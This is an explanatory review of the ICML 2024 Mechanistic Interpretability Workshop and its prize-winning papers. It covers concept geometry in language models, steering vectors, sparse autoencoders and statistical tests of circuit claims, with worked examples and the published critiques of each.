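# Accepted and prize-winning papers at the ICML 2024 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop

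## How the workshop chose its papers, and the ideas they assume

The ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024) was a one-day event in Vienna on 27 July 2024, part of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a trained neural network's weights and internal states, what computation the network performs. Training produces that computation by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until the network's answers are good, so the engineers who ran the training usually cannot explain how the network reaches a particular answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, presents this work as a way to understand and control AI systems, and also covers its risks, including that the same knowledge could help developers make models more capable.

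Seven researchers organised the workshop: Fazl Barez (University of Oxford), Lawrence Chan and Kayo Yin (both UC Berkeley), Mor Geva (Tel Aviv University), Atticus Geiger (Pr(Ai)²R Group), Neel Nanda (Google DeepMind) and Max Tegmark (MIT). In his announcement, *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* (2024), Nanda called it the first academic workshop on the subject and "a lagging indicator" of the field's growing legitimacy. Company and university researchers had worked fairly separately, with slightly different notation and vocabulary, and the organisers wanted to bring the two groups together.

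The workshop awarded three prizes and two honorable mentions. First prize went to Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) for *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, which is about how a language model arranges concepts such as "mammal" and "dog". Second prize went to a paper on InversionView, a method for reading what information a network holds at a chosen point, as the winners' institution, Saarland University, announced in *Top Paper Prize at the ICML 2024 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2024). Shi et al. (2024) took third prize for *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, which presents statistical tests for the claim that a small part of a model produces a particular behaviour. The honorable mentions went to a critique of how researchers infer causes inside networks and a study that used models trained on board games to measure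 how well one family of tools works.

| Award | Paper | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| First prize, $1,000 | *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* | Kiho Park and colleagues |
| Second prize, $500 | *InversionView* | Xinting Huang and colleagues |
| Third prize, $250 | *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* | Claudia Shi and colleagues |
| Honorable mention, no cash | *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects: Counterfactuals Pose Challenges for Interpreting Neural Networks* | Aaron Mueller |
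| Honorable mention, no cash | *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* | Adam Karvonen and colleagues |

### Selection

Authors had until 29 May 2024 to submit through OpenReview, a peer-review website, and decisions were due on 23 June. Reviewing was double blind, meaning that authors and reviewers did not know each other's identities. Short papers could be up to 4 pages and long papers up to 8. References and appendices could be any length, but reviewers did not have to read them, so a proof or control experiment in an appendix may have gone unchecked.

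The call for papers listed three criteria: originality and novelty, technical strength, and relevance to the workshop's topics. It also welcomed less standard contributions, including negative results, software, datasets, tutorials and position pieces. The workshop's site gives no separate criteria for the prizes and doesn't explain why each winner won.

The workshop was also non-archival, meaning that acceptance did not count as formal publication and authors could still publish their work elsewhere. They could submit work that was still under review at a conference or journal, or that they were presenting at another non-archival workshop. The organisers excluded only work that a peer-reviewed conference or journal had already published or accepted. An accepted paper could therefore be an early draft that its authors later changed.

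Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee (2026) count 143 submissions to the 2024 workshop in *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*. The workshop accepted 93 of them (65%), so acceptance alone is weak evidence of quality. Only five of the 143 received recognition beyond acceptance.

It is harder to establish which papers earned a talk. The day had one hour of oral presentations, two half-hour sessions of "spotlights" (shorter talks) and two hour-long poster sessions. David Bau, Asma Ghandeharioun and Chris Olah gave invited talks, and Naomi Saphra, Stella Biderman, Arthur Conmy and Geiger sat on a panel. ICML's own page for the event, *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* (Barez, Chan and colleagues), gives the same timetable, but neither version lists the papers in the oral and spotlight sessions. A personal blog post, *Review on causality for mechanistic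 interpretability in ICML 2024*, places *Missed Causes* among the "oral and spotlight papers" without separating the two kinds. No other paper has even this loose confirmation, though the prize winners may well have filled the oral hour.

### Activations, circuits and interventions

The call for papers listed six broad topics: techniques and ways to evaluate them, close qualitative study of parts of networks, superposition, applications, scaling and automation, and basic science. The proportion of accepted papers on each topic can't be given reliably. Context Awesome's reading list, *awesome interpretability in large language models*, tags three papers on vision models as coming from the workshop. An older copy, Ecosyste.ms' *Awesome-Interpretability-in-Large-Language-Models*, includes more papers that were probably accepted, but mostly without venues. Still, the accepted work has recurring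 themes, including circuits, linear representations and steering, sparse autoencoders, and how to tell whether any of these methods works. These themes all rest on a small set of ideas.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers computes long lists of numbers for each token. An *activation* is the list, or vector, that the network produces at one place for one input. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers use heavily because it is small and public, passes 768 numbers per token from each layer to the next. If the input is "The cat sat on the", the activation at the final "the" after the sixth layer is a list of 768 numbers.

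Most language models are transformers, and in a transformer these lists have a convenient structure. Each token position has a running vector, the *residual stream*, which every layer reads from and adds to. If x is the vector before a layer, the vector after it is

x + (output of the attention heads) + (output of the feed-forward network),

where attention heads are components that move information from one token position to another, and the feed-forward network works on each position separately. Nothing in the stream gets overwritten. At the end the model compares the final vector with an *unembedding vector* for every token in its vocabulary: it multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and the sum is that token's score as the next word. So if some attention head adds a vector that points along the unembedding vector for "mat", it pushes up the score of "mat" directly. Apart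 from a rescaling step before the comparison, a researcher can split the score into one contribution per component.

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections that a researcher claims carries out a particular behaviour. The standard example is the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this to a few dozen attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others use that information to steer attention away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name to the output.

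Claims like that need testing by intervention, since a head can look relevant without affecting the prediction. The simplest intervention is *ablation*, in which researchers remove the head's activation, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs, and measure how much the lead of "Mary" over "John" shrinks. *Activation patching* is more specific. Researchers run the model on a second sentence in which Mary gives the drink, so that the right answer is "John", and save the head's activation. They then run the original sentence with the saved activation in place of the head's own. If the prediction shifts from "Mary" towards "John", the head carries information about which name was repeated.

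Several accepted papers studied faster alternatives to patching every connection in a model one at a time, or applied circuit methods in new settings. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna et al. (2024) compared edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of each patch without running it, with their own variant, EAP-IG. Circuits from both methods shared many components with reference circuits found by actual interventions, but the EAP-IG circuits were more faithful, meaning they better reproduced the whole model's behaviour, so resemblance to a known circuit is a poor test of a new one. In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification Circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied the IOI task in Mamba, a language model with a different architecture. They found a bottleneck at layer 39, where one operation shifts the names forward by one position,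 and they call their results initial evidence that circuit tools also work on this architecture.

### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Besides identifying the circuits that perform a computation, researchers study what the numbers passing between the parts of a network represent. A *feature* is a property of the input or output that a network represents, such as "is an animal" or "this text is angry". Many of the workshop's papers start from the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that a model represents features as directions in its activation space. An activation on angry text would then contain more of the "anger" direction than one on calm text.

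If that is right, adding the direction by hand should make the model's output angrier. A vector used in this way is a *steering vector*. In a research note from before the workshop, Conmy and Nanda at Google DeepMind took existing steering vectors for GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the same model, and tried to break them into interpretable features in the residual stream. They found a single anger feature that improved on the original anger vector. They could interpret the wedding vector only in part, and their reconstruction steered slightly worse than the original, so a concept that people name with one word need not have a single clean direction inside the model.

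There is also a problem of space. A model with 768 numbers per token has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, and it plausibly needs to keep track of many more properties than that. *Superposition* is the hypothesis that networks cope by letting the directions overlap. A toy case shows how this can work. Take an activation with two numbers and three features, whose directions are

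(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87).

The three feature directions point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. Multiplying matching entries of the activation and a feature's direction, then adding the products, gives the reading for that feature. When only the first feature is present, the activation is (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Ignoring the negative readings leaves the correct feature. When the first two are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, (0.5, 0.87), and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the correct two features appear at half strength. When all three are present, the activation is (0, 0) and every reading is 0, so none of the features can be recovered. Superposition therefore causes little error as long as few features are active at once. This is probably true of most properties of text, since a given sentence is rarely about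 anger, chess and tax law together.

But it also makes activations hard to interpret one number at a time, because each of the two numbers in the toy example responds to more than one feature. Researchers train a small network called a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) to separate the features. From many unlabelled activations, it learns a dictionary of directions, usually far more of them than the activation has numbers. It is trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of only a few dictionary entries, with strengths that cannot be negative. In the toy example, a perfect SAE would learn the three triangle directions and describe (0.5, 0.87) by the strengths 1, 1 and 0. Real SAEs only approximate the activations they rebuild, and the training does not guarantee that a dictionary entry matches a concept a person would recognise. The general method of writing data as sparse combinations of learned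 vectors is called *dictionary learning*, the term in the title of the second honorable mention.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were a popular tool in 2024. Nanda (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders*, a talk at another workshop, called them a big focus of recent work and set out to assess their biggest problems. At ICML, Kissane et al. (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained them on the outputs of attention layers. Earlier work had left open why models have so many induction heads, which continue a pattern seen earlier in the text, when they all seem to do the same thing. The SAEs suggested that some of these heads respond to long matching stretches of text and others to short ones, and a more rigorous analysis confirmed this difference.

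*Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task* (Makelov, 2024) used the IOI sentences to test how well SAE features work for editing a model's behaviour. It compared them with supervised features, which a researcher builds from labelled examples. Features from topK, an SAE design that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest activations, came close to matching the supervised ones. The test is fair, but it depends on knowing in advance which properties matter, and nobody knows that for most of what a language model does.

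The organisers raised this kind of doubt themselves. Their list of discussion topics includes "interpretability illusions", which are explanations that look right but are spurious, and the complaint that the field studies "cherry-picked, toy tasks". They also asked for cases in which mechanistic methods beat simpler ones, such as fine-tuning, in a "fair fight". The complaint about toy tasks partly applies even to the accepted papers just described, since Kissane et al., Makelov, and Ensign and Garriga-Alonso all rely on the IOI task, a narrow family of sentences about people handing things to each other.

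### Growth after 2024

According to Arditi and colleagues, submissions rose from 143 at the first edition to 320 at the second, at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, and 801 at the third, at ICML 2026. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno put attendance at the NeurIPS edition above 600 in their proposal for the 2026 event, *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*. The third edition remained non-archival, according to the workshop's newsletter, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026). It had room for only about 200 posters, so the organisers accepted some more papers as virtual posters.

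Part of the increase came from people working alone. About 9% of submissions had a single author in 2024, compared with 24% in 2026. Arditi and colleagues, who chaired the 2026 programme, suspect that AI writing tools contributed to the overall growth, though they did not try to separate that effect from the field's natural expansion. They ran every submission and review from all three editions through Pangram, which detects AI-generated text. Pangram classified almost every 2024 review as human-written. In 2026, half of the reviews had at least one flagged passage, and 17% were flagged in full.

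The difference affects how much to trust the selections. In the analysis by Arditi and colleagues, 24 heavily AI-generated papers had both an AI-generated review and a human-written one, and the AI-generated reviews scored the papers 1.38 points higher on average. Pangram assesses only style, so a human-sounding review from 2024 may still have been careless, but this kind of bias is unlikely to have influenced the 2024 prizes.

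## Concepts as directions: the first-prize paper and steering

The linear representation hypothesis is easy to apply to a concept with a natural opposite. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" gives a direction for sex, and subtracting "king" from "queen" gives roughly the same one. "Animal" has no opposite word to subtract, and the hypothesis doesn't specify how its direction should relate to the one for "mammal". Park and colleagues tried to solve both problems, but only for a model's last step, where it turns its final activation into a choice of next token.

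### The argument

Given a text x, the model produces a final activation at the last token, the context vector λ(x). Multiplying its entries by those of token y's unembedding vector γ(y) and adding up, an operation called the dot product, gives the token's score. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′)),

where the sum runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary. In a comparison of two tokens the sum cancels, which leaves

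log [P(dog | x) / P(cat | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(dog) − γ(cat)).

Adding a vector v to the context vector therefore changes the log odds of "dog" against "cat" by v·(γ(dog) − γ(cat)), whatever the text was, and most of the paper depends on this fact.

Angles need more care. Suppose that someone doubles the first entry of every unembedding vector and halves the first entry of every context vector. All the probabilities stay the same, but the angles between unembedding vectors change, so the model's behaviour can't tell us which concepts are at right angles (orthogonal). Park, Choe and Veitch had dealt with this in an earlier paper. They chose coordinates in which concepts that can vary independently, such as the language of the output and the sex of the person it describes, have orthogonal directions. They called the dot product in these coordinates the causal inner product, and they estimate it by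 whitening the unembedding vectors:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ]).

Here E[γ] is the average unembedding vector and Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix, which describes how the vectors' entries vary together across the vocabulary. After whitening, the entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance. When Park and colleagues skipped whitening, the right angles their theory predicts did not appear.

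Adding the direction v for the feature "is an animal" to any context vector should raise the probability of animal words and do nothing else, so it should not favour dogs over cats. By the log-odds formula, v·(g(dog) − g(cat)) must then be 0, which means "dog" and "cat" have the same dot product with v. The same is true of any two animals, and of any two non-animals such as "flower" and "car". Every word in the vocabulary therefore has one of two dot products with v, and a suitable choice of origin makes the non-animal value 0. If v has length 1, the animal value is some positive number m, which Park and colleagues use as the length of the animal vector. Without such a rule, each feature would have only a direction, and subtracting one feature from another would have no definite result. They expect a trained model to fit this only approximately, with the values for animal words clustered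 around m.

The right angles come from the same requirement. Consider the vector mammal − animal. It has one dot product with all mammals, another with all other animals, and 0 with everything else, so adding it only shifts probability between mammals and other animals. Adding the animal vector must leave that balance alone, and under the causal inner product this means

animal·(mammal − animal) = 0.

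For example, let animal be (2, 0, 0), mammal (2, 3, 0) and bird (2, 0, 3). Then mammal − animal is (0, 3, 0), which is orthogonal to animal, and so is mammal − bird. Mammal and bird are not orthogonal, because they share the animal part. Their cosine is 4/13, or about 0.31, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 means orthogonal and −1 means opposite.

A category such as {mammal, bird, fish} becomes the shape with those three vectors as its corners. Park and colleagues argue that for natural categories this shape is a simplex: a triangle for three options, a tetrahedron for four, and so on. They assume that the model can give the options any mix of probabilities. If the three vectors lay on one line, moving along it could not make "fish" more likely without also changing the ratio between the probabilities of "mammal" and "bird". The simplices were a headline result in 2024, but the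 later conference version puts them in an appendix and describes categories more generally as polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides.

### The WordNet test and the objection

Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma-2B, an open Google model with 2,048 numbers per activation and a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. Their concepts came from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by "is a kind of" relations. They kept the 957 concepts with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, 593 for nouns and 364 for verbs. They estimated each concept's vector from 80% of its words, looking for a direction along which those words lie close together and far from the rest. The theory predicts a value of 1 for words that belong to a concept, and the remaining 20% averaged close to 1. The step from parent to child was also nearly orthogonal to the step from grandparent to parent, as predicted.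 But the first version of the paper did not compare these results with those for meaningless categories.

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues made that comparison in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. They had begun in an earlier post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, by running the published code on lists of emotion words and on five categories of random objects, one of which began with toaster, penguin, jelly, cactus and submarine. The plots showed much the same right angles and simplices, as did plots from random, untrained unembedding vectors.

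They attribute the geometry to the combination of whitening and high dimension. Two random vectors in n dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√n in magnitude, which for Gemma is 1/√2048, or 0.022. Whitening spreads the unembedding vectors out, so they behave more like random ones. A cosine near 0 is therefore expected even without considering what the words mean.

Golechha and colleagues illustrate this with a vocabulary of six tokens, a to f, whose vectors are assumed to be orthonormal (orthogonal and of length 1) after whitening. They invent a concept "blegg" that covers a, b and c, and a sub-concept "lant" that covers only a. They write blegg as a + b + c and lant as a, and state that blegg·(lant − blegg) is 0, but it is 1 − 3 = −2. The error is that their blegg vector is too long. The vector of length 1 in the same direction is (a + b + c)/√3, and its dot product with each blegg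 token is 1/√3, so the paper's own rule gives blegg the length 1/√3 and makes the vector (a + b + c)/3. The product is then 1/3 − 1/3 = 0. The objection holds with this correction, because "blegg" passes the test even though it is meaningless.

The paper later became an oral presentation at ICLR 2025, a format reserved for the top 1.8% of submissions, according to Park and colleagues. In his reply to critics, Park agreed that the original experiments "lacked sufficient baselines" and pointed to a revised version that had them. The ICLR version also repeats the tests on LLaMA-3-8B, a larger model from Meta, with largely similar results.

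One of the new baselines replaces each concept's parent with a randomly chosen concept. The cosine is then far from 0, which Park and colleagues take as evidence that high dimension alone doesn't explain the right angles. This evidence is weak because random vectors would also give a cosine far from 0. If two vectors r and w are orthogonal and equally long, the cosine between r and w − r is −0.71, because w − r contains −r.

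The other, much better baseline shuffles the unembedding vectors among the tokens, so that "dog" might get the vector for "sandwich", but keeps the word lists as they were. With complete lists, the parent and the child-minus-parent vector were still orthogonal. An appendix to the ICLR version proves that this holds for random vectors in general whenever the child's words are a subset of the parent's, as in the blegg example.

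They then broke the subset relation by estimating each concept from its own random 70% of words.

| Unembedding vectors | Complete word lists | Separate 70% samples |
|---|---|---|
| Real | cosine near 0 | cosine near 0 |
| Shuffled | cosine near 0 | cosine around −0.2 |

Readers can check the last entry by hand. If the vectors are random and the parent has twice as many words as its child, only about 70% of the child's sampled words also appear in the parent's sample. This makes the parent and child less similar than they would be with complete lists, and the cosine between the parent and the child-minus-parent vector is −0.24. Real vectors avoid this effect because the vectors for different mammals have something in common, even when the two samples contain different mammals.

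The shuffled baseline shows that the result is not entirely an artefact, but it supports only the finding that words of one kind have similar vectors in Gemma, which is a more modest claim than the theory. The test on unseen words shows this similarity more directly, since they average near 1 with real vectors and near 0 with shuffled ones. The near-zero cosine adds little by itself.

Park also disputed the emotion plot, which showed joy words without using an estimated joy vector. He calculated a cosine of 0.22 between joy and sadness from the critics' own lists, about ten times the chance level. This is consistent with the two concepts sharing a parent, like mammal and bird above.

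The objection to the simplices has had no comparable answer. Almost any three vectors in 2,048 dimensions form a triangle, and the ICLR version has no shuffled control for the shapes. The theory makes a sharper prediction, that the words of each category should pile up at the corners, but Park concedes that in practice they are slightly dispersed. One reader of the critics' first post repeated the plot with random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary and also got simplices, though their corners were nearer the centre than those of the animal simplices. Measuring that difference over many categories would be more useful than the plots.

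### Where the geometry comes from

If related words have similar vectors, the obvious suspect is the text that the model learned from. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, start from the observation that words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. "Tree" turns up near "plant" more often than near "organism". They measure how far each pair exceeds the rate expected if words occurred independently, and find that this excess falls roughly exponentially with distance in the WordNet tree. Their fitted curve for the example of organisms is

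1.967 × e^(−1.235d),

where d is the number of steps between two words. Each extra step cuts the average excess to about 29% of what it was.

This curve is enough to construct a set of word vectors without a language model. Nava and Wyart prove that such vectors reflect the tree's structure, from broad distinctions to fine ones. A word's position along the direction of greatest variation depends only on its depth in the tree. The next direction separates animals from plants, and the ones after that separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They found the same pattern in word2vec, a 2013 method that gives each word a vector based on its neighbours in text, and in Gemma's unembedding vectors. The pattern appeared in Gemma with or without whitening, so whitening can't be its cause.

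They also ran the first-prize paper's parent-child test on the vectors built from the curve alone. The cosines were again close to, but not exactly, 0, and swapping in the wrong parents again moved them well away from 0. Park and colleagues had derived the 90-degree angles from what a concept vector should do when added to a model, while Nava and Wyart get nearly the same angles from word counts, without assuming anything about what the vectors are for.

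I think the word counts probably explain the measurements better, but the theory covers word2vec-style training, not transformer training, and the tests leave out words with several meanings. A model could also use structure it learned from word statistics, and the cosines don't show whether it does.

Both papers look only at single tokens and the final layer. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied intermediate layers and names of several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth". For each type of relation and each level of a hierarchy, they fitted a linear map from the activation for a child, such as Osaka, to the activation for its parent, Japan. They fitted the maps on some branches and tested them on others. For places, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa. The maps needed only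 about 150 to 250 dimensions in models with 3,000 to 5,000. Places, people and organisms occupied different subspaces, but the arrangement within each was similar.

In one error, the maps took Llama 3.1 8B's activation for "dolphin" to the right immediate parent, Cetacea, but then to fish instead of mammal. They correctly placed Lionel Messi under soccer player and then athlete.

### Steering

Park and colleagues start from a definition that also describes an ideal steering vector, which changes one concept when added and leaves the others alone. The ICLR version tests this for a few pairs. Adding the plant-to-animal vector raised the log odds of animal words against plant words by 5.13 on average, while the log odds of reptiles against mammals changed by only −0.06. But the change for reptiles against mammals had a standard deviation of 1.22 across word pairs. A shift of that size multiplies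 or divides the odds by about 3.4, so individual pairs change considerably even though the average barely changes. The test also measures only next-token scores, so it doesn't show whether whole passages of generated text would change as intended.

Golechha and colleagues worried that a geometry in which joy and sadness are not opposites makes it impossible to steer both ways. This concern is valid for single-concept vectors. The cosine between joy and sadness is 0.22, so every unit added along the joy direction also adds 0.22 along the sadness direction, and subtracting joy reduces sadness too. The difference joy − sadness avoids the problem because adding it raises joy and lowers sadness. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) predicts more generally that steering one feature will shift others in proportion to their cosine. If "soft–hard" lies close to "kind–cruel",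 for instance, making a word softer should also make it kinder. In the final layer this follows from the log-odds formula, but when steering is applied at an earlier layer, the layers after it can amplify or cancel the change.

In *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Daniel Tan and colleagues tested how reliably steering works on ordinary prompts. They found that a vector's effect varied a lot from one input to the next, and that for several concepts it was brittle under reasonable changes to the prompt.

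The 2026 results from Sakata and colleagues are still mixed. Given a prompt such as "Paris is part of", they subtracted the vector for France from the activation for "Paris" at every layer and added the vector for Germany. They counted the edit as a success if "Germany" became the more likely continuation, and tested only facts that the model already got right. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B.

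| Domain | Correct parent read from the activation | Steering succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 68% | 67% |
| Research topics | 52% | 35% |
| People | 89% | 65% |
| Organisations | 93% | 57% |
| Organisms | 72% | 57% |

They could change the model's prediction for Hank Aaron from baseball to soccer, but failed to change its prediction for LeBron James from basketball to tennis. The gap between reading and steering was much wider in Qwen3 14B, a larger model from Alibaba, where they identified the right parent for 80% of organisms but changed the prediction for only 12%. A direction that reveals what a model represents can therefore work poorly for changing what the model does, so each use needs its own test.

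One direction per concept may not be enough. In another accepted paper, Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction mediates refusal in 13 chat models, although Tom Wollschläger and colleagues found several independent directions in 2025. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2025), Engels, Michaud and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to search GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that need more than one dimension. The months of the year are a simple example. Nava and Wyart cite work showing that word statistics alone can arrange them in a circle. On a circle, the direction from March to April differs from the direction from September to October, so no single vector means "one month later".

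## Testing circuits and causal claims

A circuit is a claim about which parts of a model produce a particular behaviour. Researchers usually support the claim with a faithfulness score, which measures how closely the circuit on its own reproduces the full model's behaviour. Shi et al. point out that a score of 0.2 for the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit means little without a comparison. Their third-prize paper introduces five statistical tests that provide such comparisons.

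### The five tests

Shi et al. start from three properties of an ideal circuit. The circuit alone should perform the task as well as the full model, the rest of the model should be unable to perform it, and the circuit should contain no unnecessary edges. An edge is a connection that carries one component's output to another's input. To run a circuit alone, they replace the signal on every edge outside it, usually with the activation from a corrupted input, such as the same sentence with different names.

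Shi et al. turn each property into a test with a null hypothesis, which is a claim assumed to be true at the start. They reject it when data at least as extreme as theirs would occur less than 5% of the time if the claim were true.

The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the full model. Its null hypothesis is that this happens on 40% to 60% of inputs. The test ignores the size of the differences, so a circuit that always scores 0.001 below the full model fails, while one that scores far above it on half the inputs and far below it on the other half passes.

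Shi et al. test independence by removing the circuit and checking whether the scores of the remaining model still vary with the full model's. The null hypothesis is that the two sets of scores are unrelated. They estimate how strong a relation chance alone would produce by shuffling the full model's scores among the inputs and measuring the relation again.

To test minimality, Shi et al. compare the circuit's edges with random edges that stand in for useless ones. They add a random path to the circuit, remove one edge of that path, and record how much the score changes, repeating this 1,000 to 10,000 times. The null hypothesis for each edge in the original circuit is that removing it changes the score more than 90% of the random removals did. The circuit fails the test if they reject this hypothesis for any edge, after correcting for the number of edges tested.

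A circuit passes each of the three tests when the test does not reject the null hypothesis. Passing is weak evidence, because the test may have had too little data to reject the hypothesis. Shi et al. did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real fault.

Shi et al.'s two "flexible" tests compare a candidate circuit with random circuits. In the sufficiency test, the candidate wins if it is more faithful than a random circuit. In the partial necessity test, it wins if removing it does more damage than removing a random circuit. The null hypothesis in both is that the candidate wins at most 90% of the time, and the candidate passes only if that hypothesis is rejected. Shi et al. draw 100 random circuits, building each by joining random paths from the model's input to its output until it has the chosen number of edges.

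Suppose that a candidate with 50 edges is more faithful than 96 of 100 random circuits with 50 edges. If its true chance of winning were 0.9, the probability of 96 or more wins would be

P(X ≥ 96) = Σ C(100, k) × 0.9^k × 0.1^(100−k) ≈ 0.024,

where k runs from 96 to 100. This p-value is below 0.05, so the candidate passes. With 95 wins the p-value would be 0.058 and it would fail.

The p-value of 0.024 is not the probability that the circuit is wrong, and it doesn't measure how faithful the circuit is. Suppose the full model scores "Mary" 4 points above "John", the candidate circuit scores it 1 point above, and the random circuits score the two names about equally. The candidate could then beat all 100 random circuits, with a p-value of 0.9^100, or about 0.00003, while reproducing only a quarter of the full model's score difference. The test could also miss a better circuit of the same size,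 if one exists, because 100 random draws are very unlikely to include it.

### Hand-built and discovered circuits

Shi et al. tested six circuits. Two came from Tracr, a compiler that turns small programs into transformer weights. One of these reverses a sequence, and the other computes what proportion of the tokens are "x". Researchers had discovered the other four in trained models. The IOI and greater-than circuits are in GPT-2 small. The greater-than task is to continue "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73. The induction circuit, in a two-layer toy model, completes "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". The docstring circuit, in a four-layer toy model, predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation.

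| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | Removal worse than removing a random circuit of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, reverse | pass | pass | pass | not reported |
| Tracr, proportion | pass | pass | pass | not reported |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | disputed | fail |

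The docstring entry is marked "disputed" because the circuit passes minimality according to the paper's main text but fails it according to an appendix, where fewer than half of its edges are distinguishable from random ones.

The Tracr circuits did better because their models were built by compiling known programs into the weights. The program determines which components matter, and the rest of the model contributes nothing to the task. The circuit and the model therefore give identical outputs, so neither ever outscores the other. The equivalence test cannot run in this case, and the circuits pass by construction. These results are a check on the tests, not evidence that ordinary models contain circuits.

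Training a language model rewards good predictions but doesn't require the model to keep a task inside a few components. Researchers choose a circuit by keeping the components with large effects, which leaves out many small contributions. This probably explains why the discovered circuits did so badly on equivalence. They outscored the full model on 3% of inputs for induction, 7% for greater-than, 10% for docstring and 24% for IOI.

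The IOI and greater-than circuits were still significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. This is less impressive than it sounds, because even a large random circuit can easily miss an essential edge. If a task needs 50 particular edges and a random circuit includes each independently with probability 0.9, the chance that it contains all 50 is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.

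Shi et al. could also remove about 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit and about half of those in the greater-than circuit without making either circuit less faithful.

For IOI and greater-than, Shi et al. found that removing the circuit did more damage than removing the whole model, which counts against removal as a measure of circuit quality. This happened when they replaced activations with those from corrupted inputs, but not when they used zeros, so the damage depends partly on the replacement values.

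Averages can also hide failures on particular inputs. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), another accepted paper, looked for the inputs on which the outputs of three of these circuits differ most from the full model's. It combined 1,000 ordinary inputs with 1,000 corrupted ones and measured the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the model's, which is 0 when both give every token the same probability.

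| Circuit | Mean KL divergence | 99th percentile | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

In the worst IOI case, Sean and Tiffany go to the house, and Sean gives a basketball to someone. The full model predicts "Tiffany", but the circuit predicts "them". Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts outside the circuit become active for romantic objects, since "kiss" and "necklace" appear in six of the ten worst cases. But "basketball" appears in the other four, so romantic objects can't explain all of them.

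The greater-than circuit held up best. It failed all three idealised tests, including those for completeness and minimality, but its top answer matched the model's in all ten of its worst cases.

The means are high partly because uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso made the test harsher by dropping a restriction from the original IOI experiments, which used corrupted sentences with the same place and object as the ordinary ones. When they restored the restriction, the mean for IOI fell from 5.15 to 0.59, though the worst case was still more than 15 standard deviations above the mean.

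### Causes that ablation misses

All of these experiments remove or replace something and look for a change. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces this reasoning to the philosopher David Lewis. Lewis defined an event E as counterfactually dependent on C if E happens when C does and would not have happened without C. He noted that C can cause E without meeting this condition.

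Mueller's standard example is two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock would have broken it, so the breakage depends on neither one alone. The same thing can happen in a network, for example when component B is on (1) if A₁ or A₂ is on, and off (0) otherwise.

| Intervention | A₁ | A₂ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ablate A₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ablate A₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
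| Ablate both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When either of two components is enough to produce a behavior, a researcher who ablates them one at a time measures an effect of 0 for each and discards both, although together they are the entire cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Testing every combination of components would solve the problem, but 100 components have about 10^30 combinations.

A related case, preemption, is well documented in language models. The IOI circuit has backup heads that do little until someone ablates the main ones. Mueller writes that ablation would find the main component and miss the backup, but this is only true if the backup is weaker. If the main head contributes 1 and the backup would contribute 0.7 in its place, ablating the main head has an effect of 0.3 and ablating the backup has none. If the backup would also contribute 1, ablating either head alone has no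 effect, so ablation would miss both.

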